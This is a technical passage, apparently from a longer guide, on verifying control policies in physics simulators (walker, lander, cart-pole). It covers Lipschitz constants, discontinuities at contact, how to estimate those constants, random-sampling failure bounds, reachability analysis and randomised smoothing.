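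gmgn's code also counts a run as failed if the hull moves back past the left end of the track. The copy of the walker's documentation in rldurham, a teaching library, leaves this rule out. Both this rule and the fall rule are applied after the physics step, so they don't affect the transition function.

### The rangefinder

The rangefinder sends ten rays from the hull. The first points straight down and the others tilt progressively forward, up to 77° from vertical. Their directions don't change when the hull tilts. Each reading is the distance to the ground as a fraction of 5.33 metres, or 1 if the ray hits nothing.

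In the hardcore version, the lidar readings jump at the edges of obstacles. The hull starts 2.27 metres above the ground, and at that height the vertical ray reads 0.43. Pits are 1.87 metres deep with vertical walls, so when the hull crosses the edge of one at the same height, the reading jumps to 0.78. The reading from a forward ray also jumps when the ray moves past the far edge of a stump's top and hits the ground behind it.

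On the normal version's ground, eight of the ten rays can't jump. A ray can skip over a crest only if the ground behind the crest falls more steeply than the ray does. The rules that generate the ground limit its slope to 0.46, and the eight steepest rays all have slopes of at least 0.57. The other two could jump behind an unusually steep crest, but on level ground they don't reach the surface when the hull is at its starting height.

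According to rldurham, the rangefinder in version 3 of the walker returns the nearest surface along each ray, while earlier versions returned the furthest. Results about the older rangefinder therefore don't apply to the current one.

### The observation and the full state

Apart from Box2D's internal variables, 14 numbers describe the walker's motion: the hull's two coordinates and angle, four joint angles, and the rates at which these seven change. The walker's observation has 24 numbers, made up of 12 of these 14 (all but the hull's coordinates), two contact flags and ten distance readings. The lander's motion has 10 such numbers, including the angles of its two hinged legs and the rates at which those angles change. Its observation leaves out these four leg values.

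The rangefinder makes the missing coordinates less of a problem, but it also gives the policy a discontinuous input. If the observations of two nearby states differ by at most O times the difference between the states, the closed-loop constant is at most L + M·P·O. No such O exists where a flag or a distance reading jumps. A policy with a Lipschitz constant of 4, the limit that Barbara and colleagues used for their pendulum, could change its action by up to 4 when one flag changes, which is enough to reverse a motor completely because each action only ranges from −1 to 1.

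The observation can jump without the state jumping. When the hull passes the edge of a pit, its position and velocity change gradually and only the readings jump. The transition function can therefore be Lipschitz at that moment even though the closed loop is not. At a footfall, both the state and the observation jump.

### What a fixed seed does

Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, but runs from nearby starting states can still behave differently because the lander's velocity jumps at touchdown whatever the seed.

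In the lander, however, a fixed seed keeps the noise from adding jumps. The code draws two random numbers at every step, even when no engine fires, so two runs with the same seed get the same numbers at the same step whatever actions they take. If it drew them only when an engine fired, a single step where one run fired an engine and the other didn't would give the runs different random numbers for every later burst.

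The walker's code draws random numbers only during a reset, for the ground, the starting push and the decorative clouds, so the simulation is deterministic after that.

A tester also can't treat the seed as a coordinate of the test case. Seeds 1 and 2 produce unrelated ground, so a policy's pass with one doesn't bound its result with the other. The lander's seven random ground heights could serve as coordinates, because a small change in a height changes the ground only slightly.

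Even repeating a run exactly takes some care. rldurham's documentation recommends setting a seed only once, after which resets without a seed continue the same sequence of random numbers. That suits training, but a tester who wants the same ground and noise in every run has to pass the seed at every reset. In version 2 of the lander, the seed also doesn't control the wind, which starts from a separate random number chosen when the program creates the simulator. Version 2 also doesn't fully delete the old physics world between episodes, which could make runs differ. Gymnasium fixed this in version 3, which also resets the wind for each episode.

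The engine's version also matters. EnvPool, a library with its own implementations of these simulators, now checks its results against version 3 of Gymnasium's Box2D tasks, but its older releases followed Gym with version 2.3.5 of the Box2D package.

### Where the assumption holds

With the action and random draws fixed, the lander's transition in flight has a Lipschitz constant of at most about 1.3 per step for position, angle and velocities. This bound holds at any speed, provided the craft is high enough that no part of it can reach the ground during the step. At 5 m/s, that condition excludes only about the last 10 centimetres above the ground, but every landing passes through them. There, the positions still change continuously, but the velocities and flags can jump.

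A tester can therefore use the Lipschitz constant to check the approach, such as whether the craft is slow and upright two metres above the pad, but not to determine whether it lands safely. Even for the approach, the constant applies only to groups of runs in which the policy fires the same engines at the same steps.

The walker has no comparable flight phase, because its feet are on or near the ground throughout. For a fixed action, its transition function is locally Lipschitz on regions where the same parts stay in contact in the same way and no joint reaches or leaves a stop. The exception is the few millimetres that position corrections can add. Each footfall takes the walker from one region to another, and its velocities can jump at the boundary. On normal ground, the contact flags are almost the only part of the observation that can jump when the state does not. On the hardcore track,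 the rangefinder can also jump in this way at every stump, step and pit.

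## Estimating the constant from simulator runs

A tester can't always derive the constant from the equations. The engine may be closed source, or, like Box2D, it may compute motion through rounds of corrections that no short formula describes. The tester can instead run the simulator from pairs of nearby states and measure how far apart they end up.

### The basic estimator

To estimate the one-step constant L, the tester repeats these steps:

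1. Choose a state at random from the region of interest.
2. Copy it and shift the copy by a small distance d.
3. Apply the same action to both, with the same random draws.
4. Divide the distance between the two next states by d.
5. Keep the largest ratio so far.

The copied simulator state must include hidden variables such as Box2D's stored impulses, because a difference in them can look like a jump in the transition function. Both runs must also use the same random draws. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* points out that noise can give two identical inputs different outputs, in which case the ratio of output distance to input distance has a zero denominator.

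The same procedure estimates the run constant K if the tester runs the simulator from both states to the end and compares the safety margins. In cart-pole, each pair then takes up to 1,000 simulator steps instead of two.

The result can never exceed L, because L is the least upper bound of the ratio over all pairs. It is usually below L, because to reach L the tester would have to find both the most sensitive state and the most sensitive direction in which to shift it. At cart-pole's upright position, where the equations give a factor of 1.18, a shift in a random direction gives about 1.01 on average, and only about one direction in 270 gives 1.17 or more.

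Shifting one variable at a time is enough to find the largest factor in any direction. In cart-pole, four small shifts give the four columns of the one-step matrix, and the norm of that matrix is that factor. But it applies to only one state, and other states may be more sensitive.

An estimate that is too low invalidates any proof that relies on it. Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, design controllers for systems whose dynamics are partly unknown, using an estimated Lipschitz constant for the unknown part. Their proof that the controller stabilises the true system still holds if the estimate is too high, but not if it is too low. Small errors also compound over many steps. If a one-step constant is 1% too low, the bound for 500 steps is too low by a factor of about 152.

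One remedy is to multiply the largest ratio by a safety factor, as DeepNNC does, but the data don't show how large the factor must be. Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this method, citing a proof that it is unreliable even for functions that are Lipschitz everywhere.

### Estimating the upper limit statistically

Two other methods use the distribution of the measured ratios to estimate how far the true limit lies above the largest one.

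*Planning with Learned Dynamics* draws pairs in batches and records the largest ratio in each batch. According to extreme value theory, the distribution of these maxima approaches one of three families as the batches grow. Only one of them, the reverse Weibull, has an upper limit. Its formula for the probability that a maximum is at most w is

exp( −((γ − w)/α)^β ) for w below γ.

Here α and β set the width and shape, and γ is the upper limit, which equals the Lipschitz constant. The method fits all three to the recorded maxima and checks the fit with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares the fitted curve with the data. It then adds a margin to γ, equal to 1.96 standard errors for 97.5% confidence.

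For a robot arm simulated in MuJoCo, the fitted limit was 0.087 and the margin 0.001. These figures describe the error of a learned model of the arm, so they don't show how sensitive the arm's own motion is. The confidence level is exact only for infinitely large batches, and this estimate used 275 samples. Passing the test means only that the maxima were not clearly inconsistent with the curve.

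The test can also miss a jump, because pairs with very large ratios are rare. Ratios across a jump have no upper limit, so with enough data the maxima would stop fitting a reverse Weibull curve. But if the tester draws both states independently from an n-dimensional region, the chance that a pair straddles the jump with a ratio above w falls in proportion to 1/w^(n+1). For the lander's ten motion variables, doubling w makes such pairs 2,048 times rarer.

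Chakrabarty and colleagues use kernel density estimation instead. They compute the ratio for every pair in a dataset, place a smooth bump at each ratio, and add the bumps to form a curve showing how common each ratio is. Their estimate is the largest ratio at which the curve is still above a small threshold, such as 0.01. Because the bumps have width, the estimate can exceed the largest measured ratio, and lowering the threshold raises it further.

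Tests of the method used five functions with known constants, including one built to make the safety-factor method fail. Each setting was repeated 100 times, and every estimate was above the true value. For x − x³/3 between −1 and 1, whose constant is 1, the average estimate was 1.018 from 100 data points and 1.005 from 500. Across the five functions, the estimates exceeded the true constant by an average of about 0.5% to 15%.

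All five functions are continuous and have a single input, which makes their constants much easier to estimate than a simulator's. The method assumes that the data surround the place where the function is steepest. A theorem in the paper also assumes that the function is twice differentiable, which rules out contact. The theorem shows that the largest measured ratio approaches the true constant from below, but the number of samples needed can grow as 1/δ^(2n−1), where δ is the tolerated error and n the number of inputs. Halving δ then takes twice as many samples with one input, 128 times as many with four and about 524,000 times as many with ten. The theorem does not prove that the smoothed estimate lies above the true constant, so the evidence for that comes from the results on the five test functions.

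### Testing for a jump by halving the distance

A large ratio can come from a jump or from a steep but continuous change. To find out which, the tester can run the simulator from the midpoint between the two states, keep the half with the larger difference in results, and repeat. The ratio never falls, because the half kept has at least half the original difference over half the distance. If the function is Lipschitz, the ratio can't exceed L, so it levels off. At a jump, the difference stays about the same while the distance halves, so the ratio roughly doubles each time.

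For example, the triangle wave in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* turns a value back at the edge of its range, while the wrapping rule that the paper rejected sends it from 1 to 0. Wrapping turns inputs of 0.95 and 1.03 into 0.95 and 0.03, so the ratio of output distance to input distance is 11.5. The midpoint, 0.99, is unchanged, so the jump lies between 0.99 and 1.03, where the ratio is 24. The next two halvings give 49 and 99. The triangle wave turns the original inputs into 0.10 and 0.06, a ratio of 0.5. One halving raises the ratio to 2, and further halvings leave it there.

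A few doublings do not establish a jump. The table shows cart-pole with 2 newtons of dry friction and with the same friction smoothed by tanh(v/0.01). The two carts move at equal speeds in opposite directions, with the poles upright and at rest, and receive the same push.

| Difference in cart velocity (m/s) | Ratio with dry friction | Ratio with smoothed friction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
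| 0.02 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 13.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.005 | 27.6 | 6.4 |
| 0.0025 | 55.7 | 6.5 |
| 0.00125 | 112 | 6.5 |

The two kinds of friction look almost the same at a velocity difference of 0.04 m/s. The estimate for smoothed friction settles only once the difference is well below 0.01 m/s, the scale of the smoothing.

A ratio that grows by a factor of about 1.4 per halving suggests a square root, as with the ball that grazes a ceiling.

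The test works only if the tester starts with a pair on opposite sides of the jump, and random sampling may not provide one because a jump usually lies on a surface with no thickness. For the ball falling at 5 m/s, the velocity after one step jumps at a starting height of 10 centimetres. If the starting heights range over a metre, a pair 1 micrometre apart straddles the jump with a probability of about one in a million, so a million such pairs have a 37% chance of missing it. A pair 10 centimetres apart straddles it about one time in ten, and the resulting velocities differ by 8 m/s.

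It is therefore better to begin with widely spaced pairs of states and halve the distance between those whose results differ most. If the simulator reports contact, the tester can also choose pairs whose contact flags differ after the step. Wide pairs can still miss jumps that cancel out. For example, two walkers on opposite sides of a pit may get the same rangefinder reading, although the reading jumps at both edges.

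Rounding limits how many times the tester can halve the distance. Box2D stores numbers in single precision, so neighbouring numbers near 10 are about 0.000001 apart. To keep the rounding error in the ratio to about 1%, the two states must be at least 0.0001 apart. Starting from a distance of 0.1, this allows about ten halvings. Gymnasium's cart-pole calculates in double precision, which allows about 40, but it rounds the observation to single precision, so the tester should read the internal state instead.

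Below this limit, rounding can look like a jump. The difference in results can't shrink below the spacing between stored numbers, so the ratio may start doubling again. The size of the difference usually distinguishes the two cases: it stays near 8 m/s for the ball and near 0.000001 for rounding. If the ratio is still doubling at the limit, the cause could also be a very steep continuous change. Whether the change is steep or a true jump hardly matters for the covering argument, because a constant that large is of no practical use.

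### Measured constants for a drone

*Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, first posted in 2025, estimates constants for a simulated drone that flies to a target among moving obstacles. The sampled pairs come from flights of a policy with standard training and a "robust" policy trained against an adversary that interfered with its actions. The last column gives the 95th-percentile slope of the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action. The critic's slope exceeds this figure at 5% of the sampled points.

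| Policy and observations | Reward | Transitions | Critic | Critic's 95th-percentile slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, normal | 0.414 | 1.509 | 0.515 | 1.097 |
| Standard, perturbed | 0.616 | 1.127 | 0.437 | 0.995 |
| Robust, normal | 0.505 | 1.420 | 6.047 | 8.069 |
| Robust, perturbed | 0.239 | 1.094 | 5.584 | 8.402 |

The perturbation changes the policy's observations but not the drone's equations of motion. The estimates of the transition Lipschitz constant are therefore lower under perturbation because the data are different, not because the simulator is smoother.

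Any finite set of distinct pairs gives finite ratios, even if the function has a jump, so the finite estimates that the paper presents as a check on its smoothness assumptions cannot confirm them. The drone's reward has a jump because coming within 0.5 units of the target adds a bonus of 3 points. Its true Lipschitz constant is therefore infinite, yet the estimates range from 0.239 to 0.616. Either the sample included no close pair on opposite sides of the 0.5-unit boundary, or the published figures are not the largest ratios.

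The motion also has a jump at the target. Away from obstacles, the drone's basic velocity points towards the target and has constant magnitude, so two drones on opposite sides of the target move in opposite directions however close together they are. This matters only if the flight continues as far as the target.

The critic's estimated constants are also too low, provided they use the same units as the reported slopes. A Lipschitz constant can't be smaller than the function's slope at any point, but in every row the 95th-percentile slope is higher than the estimated constant.

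The transition figures support a lower bound on the constant. With the rescaled variables, the distance between at least one sampled pair under the robust policy grew by a factor of 1.42 or more in a single step.

### Simulators with a known constant

The best way to check an estimator is to run it on a simulator whose constant the tester already knows. The artificial problems in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* are suitable, although they were designed to diagnose learning algorithms. In these problems, a triangle wave acts on every state variable, which makes the one-step constant exactly 2 for a fixed action.

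An estimator that uses very close pairs should find this value almost immediately, because the slope has the same size nearly everywhere. The test can therefore expose a coding error, but it doesn't show whether the estimator would find a rare steep spot. The test is harder for estimators that draw both states from the whole range, because a pair gives a ratio of 2 only if none of its variables crosses a fold in the wave. With the default eight state variables, at most one pair in 256 meets this condition.

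When the action varies as well as the state, the paper gives a bound of 2·max(1, ‖W‖), where W is the matrix that converts actions into changes of state. This is correct if the distance between two inputs is the state difference plus the action difference, but it can fail for Euclidean distance. With one state variable and one action, W is 1 and the bound is 2. Raising both the state and the action by 0.01 can change the next state by 0.04. The Euclidean distance between the original and changed inputs is about 0.014, so the ratio is about 2.8, and a tester relying on the published bound would wrongly conclude that the estimator was faulty.

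These environments exclude discontinuous dynamics by design. A tester could check the halving test by replacing the triangle wave with the wrapping rule, which puts jumps at known places.

### Finding engine bugs with pairs of runs

In *PHYFU*, Xiao, Liu and Wang (2023) compare pairs of runs to find bugs in physics engines. They tested Taichi, Google's Brax, NVIDIA's Warp and Stanford's Nimble, all of which compute gradients as well as motion. They assume that the simulated process is deterministic, frictionless and not chaotic, and that the final state depends continuously on the starting state. They argue that, under these conditions, two different starting states can't lead to the same final state if the external forces are the same.

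The tool PHYFU shifts a starting state slightly, then uses the engine's gradients to adjust the shift and try to make both runs end in the same state. If the final states remain apart, it reports a gradient error. If they nearly coincide while the starting states still clearly differ, it reports an error in the simulated motion.

PHYFU reported errors for 5,932 of 80,000 inputs across eight setups. Choosing starting points by adaptive random testing increased the number of reports by more than 13% in every setup and by 195% in one. With the developers' help, Xiao and colleagues traced seven bugs, and the developers had fixed two by publication. When several objects collided at once in Nimble, the engine applied each impulse twice. Brax handled contact only at the end of each time step, although objects can touch at any point within it.

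Some reports may be false alarms. Xiao and colleagues set the thresholds by hand, and 341 of the flagged inputs showed no obvious error pattern. Correct physics can also violate their assumptions, as when balls dropped from different heights come to rest at the same place.

PHYFU doesn't estimate a Lipschitz constant. Its check on motion looks for different starting states that lead to the same final state, whereas the constant limits how much the distance between states can grow. A simulator that sent every start to the same final state would have a constant of zero but fail this check every time. PHYFU also assumes continuity without testing it, so a jump at contact could make the gradient search fail even if the engine worked as designed. To look for jumps, a tester would have to reverse the check on motion, flagging nearby starts whose final states are far apart and then halving the distance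 between the starts.

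## What can be tested without the assumption

If a simulator's state transitions are discontinuous, there may be no finite Lipschitz constant for a whole run, and the covering argument then cannot be used to draw conclusions about starting states between the tested ones. A tester can instead sample starting states at random, analyse each contact pattern separately, evaluate the average result over randomly perturbed starting states, or exclude the regions that contain discontinuities.

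### Random sampling and the 3/n rule

Suppose the tester draws n starts independently from some distribution, and the policy fails from a fraction p of the starts in that distribution. All n runs pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when

n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher, n clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. A tester who sees 100,000 clean runs can therefore put the failure rate below 0.00003 with 95% confidence.

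The derivation uses neither continuity nor the number of dimensions, so 100,000 clean runs give the same bound for cart-pole's four starting values as for humanoid's 47. If the tester accepts only a one-in-a-billion chance of being wrong, the 3 in the formula becomes 20.7, so reaching the same bound takes only about seven times as many runs.

When some runs fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is the highest rate at which so few failures would still be reasonably likely. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) call this the holdout method in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*. For a cart-pole policy that failed in 226 of 100,000 random runs, the 95% upper limit is about 252 in 100,000.

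The runs must be independent, which excludes adaptive random testing and fuzzing because both choose later starting states based on earlier results. Repeated testing also weakens the bound. If a developer tests 20 versions of a policy and each has a true failure rate of 3/n, there is a 64% chance that at least one completes n runs without a failure. For all 20 bounds to hold together with 95% confidence, each must rise from 3/n to 6/n.

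A low failure rate also gives little information about where the failures are. In four dimensions, a rate of 0.00003 could still mean that every starting point fails in a cube whose sides are 7% of each range. If the policy always starts inside that cube in actual use, every run will fail.

Drug regulators use the same rule when no patient in a trial has had a given side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it also works for subgroups, such as patients of one age. A tester can apply it to part of the starting range. If one corner of the lander's range covers a sixteenth of the area, about 6,250 of 100,000 evenly distributed random runs start there. If they all pass, then by the rule the failure rate in that corner is below 0.048%.

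### What black-box reachability still assumes

Reachability analysis determines which states a system can reach, or which initial states lead to failure. Several recent methods do this from simulator runs alone, without the equations of motion, but they rely on other assumptions instead.

Dietrich and colleagues compare three ways to bound the probability that a new run ends outside an estimated set of reachable states. Besides the holdout method, they consider conformal prediction, which adjusts the set's boundary using fresh runs, and scenario optimisation, which fits the smallest set of a given shape around the samples. All three require independent samples. In a test on a chaotic oscillator with 1,500 fresh runs, the holdout method gave an upper bound of 2.3% and conformal prediction gave 2.8%. Dietrich and colleagues generally recommend the holdout method when the tester wants a tight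 bound with few assumptions.

An estimate can satisfy such a bound and still miss an entire region, provided that runs rarely end there. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, ask what it takes to guarantee that every reachable state lies within a distance r of the estimate. They assume that the system's rate of change has a Lipschitz constant L, that the set of starts has no thin spikes, and that the sampling never becomes too sparse anywhere in that set. The number of samples needed after time T then grows roughly as

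(e^(LT)/r)^D,

where D is the number of state variables. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method using independent samples can avoid this growth. A tester who wants to cover every state, not just most of the probability, therefore needs the Lipschitz assumption again and pays much the same price as in the covering argument.

In their experiments with a simulated robot arm in MuJoCo, dimension has a similar effect. At the rates they measured, halving the error takes about 12 times as many random samples for an arm with two links (four state variables) and 65 times as many for one with four links (eight variables). Choosing the starting states adaptively reduces these factors to about 7 and 23.

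*Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) describes earlier data-driven methods for nonlinear systems that need a Lipschitz constant and the largest gap in the data, and probabilistic methods that need neither but whose guarantees apply only to the distribution that produced the data.

*Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024) presents a method for finding the states from which no controller can prevent failure. The method tries many actions from each sampled state and estimates the rate of change by dividing the change in state by the time step. From these estimates, it computes a set of safe states and a policy that should keep the system safe.

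The method assumes that the tester can start the simulator from any state, that the same equations apply at all times, and that the time step is small. Contact undermines the last assumption, because the estimated acceleration grows as the step shrinks instead of settling on a value. When a ball falling at 5 m/s bounces up at 3 m/s, its velocity changes by 8 m/s within one step, so the estimate is 400 m/s² for a step of 0.02 seconds and 8,000 m/s² for a step of 0.001 seconds.

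The final guarantee doesn't depend on these estimates being accurate. Chilakamarri and colleagues run the learned safety policy from randomly sampled states and shrink the safe set until they can bound the share of failures within it, so poor estimates make the safe set smaller.

The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot that had to avoid an obstacle. With failures limited to 0.1% of the safe set, it left 8.4% of all states outside that set, compared with 17.5% for the best competing method. A tester can check a fixed policy in the same way, by choosing a proposed safe region by any means and then sampling new starting states inside it.

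### Splitting the states by contact

Verification researchers can treat a simulator with contact as a hybrid system. A hybrid system has several modes, each with its own rule of motion, and rules for when it switches modes and what the switch changes. For the lander, the modes could be in flight, left foot down, right foot down and both feet down.

Suppose two balls are 9.9 and 9.8 centimetres above a floor, both falling at 5 m/s, and both bounce within the same 0.02-second step. They end the step 0.6 and 1.2 millimetres above the floor, both rising at 3 m/s, so the gap between them shrinks from 1 millimetre to 0.6. The 8 m/s jump in velocity appears only between a ball that bounces during the step and one that doesn't. The run constant K can therefore be finite among runs that go through the same modes at the same steps, and the covering argument works within each such group.

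Starting states near the edge of a group need separate treatment. A verifier can follow a whole set of states instead of a single run. When the set reaches the floor, the verifier splits it, applies the bounce to the part that touches, and follows both parts. If no part reaches a failure, this proves that every starting state in the original set passes, which random sampling can't do.

Splitting by mode also removes the jumps caused by contact flags, because the flags are constant within a mode if they are accurate. It doesn't remove the jumps caused by switching engines on and off, so each combination of engines needs its own mode.

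The main drawback is the number of groups. If the lander's first foot can touch down at any of 100 simulator steps, the second foot follows within 20 steps, and either foot can land first, there are 4,000 possible sequences before counting bounces and engine commands. If a walker takes ten steps and each footfall can come at any of five moments, there are almost 10 million. Many of these sequences may never occur, but the tester has to rule them out. Comparing runs only after both have landed can merge groups that differ by a single simulator step.

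The tester also needs a valid constant for each mode. As Liu and colleagues point out, tight constants are rarely available for learned controllers, and a constant estimated from runs, as in DryVR, may be too low. Splitting the runs doesn't help with grazing contact either, because the outcome can change infinitely steeply within the group of runs that just touch.

### Averaging over noise

A tester can avoid the jump in a pass/fail verdict by estimating the probability of failure instead. Let F(s) be the probability that a run fails when it starts from s plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each starting value. F is Lipschitz with a constant of about 0.4/σ in any simulator, however many jumps there are in its state transitions.

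With one starting value, moving s by d moves the bell curve of possible starts by d without changing its shape. F rises most if the runs fail exactly where the new curve is higher than the old one. The curves cross halfway between their centres, so the largest possible rise is the probability that the noise lies within d/2 of zero. The bell curve's peak is 1/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.4/σ, so this probability is at most 0.4d/σ. With several starting values, the two distributions differ only along the direction of the move, so the same bound holds with d as the Euclidean distance.

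This technique, called randomised smoothing, comes from work on protecting image classifiers against small changes to their inputs. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) proves the result for any function with values between 0 and 1. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) notes that smoothing works with any classifier as a black box, but takes a lot of computation and gives only probabilistic guarantees.

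If the tester scales each starting range to 0–1 and sets σ to 0.01, the constant is about 40. Two starts 0.001 apart then have failure probabilities that differ by at most 0.04. This bound is too loose to be useful for rare failures, but the 2019 paper also proves a tighter one. Let z be the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction F(s) of the area to its left. Moving the start by d changes z by at most d/σ.

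| Distance from a start with F = 0.001 | Limit on F from the constant of 40 | Limit on F from the tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.0014 |
| 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.018 |

For the lander's two starting values, a grid of 5,041 centres puts every start within 0.01 of a centre. If about 11,500 noisy runs from each centre all finished without a failure, they would show with 95% joint confidence that F is at most 0.001 at every centre, and therefore at most 0.018 everywhere in the range. This takes 58 million runs. The same procedure for cart-pole's four starting values would take about 2 trillion.

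The result is about an average, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular start passes. In four dimensions, every start within 0.003 of s could fail while F(s) is only 0.001. Reducing σ to 0.001 shrinks the radius of such a region tenfold but raises the constant to 400.

The average, F, is the risk the tester wants to know if the start varies in practice by the amount σ represents. For the lander's default range of starting pushes, σ = 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 0.08 m/s in each component of the initial velocity. If only one exact start matters and the simulator is deterministic, a single run gives the answer.

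### Setting aside the regions with jumps

Another option is to use the Lipschitz assumption only where it appears to hold. Ke and colleagues do this in CCIL, which generates extra training examples from demonstrations. While learning a model of the transitions, CCIL adds a little noise to the recorded states and penalises the model if its predictions change too steeply. One variant allows exceptions at individual data points but penalises their number. Another gives less weight to points that a smooth model can't fit.

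CCIL then generates states from which an action should lead back to a demonstrated state, and rejects any that are too far from the demonstrations. The model's prediction error at a generated state is at most its error at the demonstrated state plus (K₁ + K₂) times the distance between the two states. K₁ and K₂ are the local Lipschitz constants of the real and learned transitions, so the bound fails if there is a jump between the two states.

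On a simulated pendulum, the average error was 0.024, below the theoretical bound of about 0.065. When Ke and colleagues added a wall that reversed the pendulum's velocity, the generated examples still improved the policy, but by less. CCIL scored highest on four of eight walking and manipulation tasks that commonly involve contact.

Discarding difficult regions is a bigger problem for a tester than for CCIL. A training method that discards an example loses a little data, but a tester who discards a start no longer knows whether the policy passes there. Excluding every lander run with a jump would leave no landings to judge, and the walker has the same problem from its first footfall. If failures happen mainly at contact, the remaining runs can look safe because the tester has removed the dangerous ones.

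The approach is more useful when jumps affect only a small part of the range of starting states, because the tester can sample that part separately. Suppose it makes up 2% of the range, and the covering argument rules out failures in the other 98%. If 3,000 runs from random starts within the 2% all pass, the failure rate there is below 0.1% with 95% confidence, and the rate for evenly distributed starts over the whole range is below 0.002%. Sampling the whole range would take 150,000 runs without a failure to give the same bound. But if the tester has overlooked a jump in the other 98%, the 0.002% bound may be wrong.

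### Choosing a method

| What the tester wants to know | Suitable method | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the policy fail in normal use? | random sampling from the starts that occur in use | doesn't locate the failures |
| Does every start in a region pass? | splitting by contact, with a proven constant for each mode | too many sequences if contact is frequent |
| How risky is a start that can be set only approximately? | averaging over noise of the same size | individual starts may still fail |
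| Is the policy safe away from a few known jumps? | setting those regions aside and sampling them separately | can miss unknown jumps |
| Could a better policy have avoided this failure? | black-box reachability | approximate, and less reliable near contact |

For the bipedal walker, random sampling is the most practical starting point because the tester doesn't have to track every footfall. For the lander, a tester can combine a Lipschitz bound for the approach with random sampling for the touchdown.
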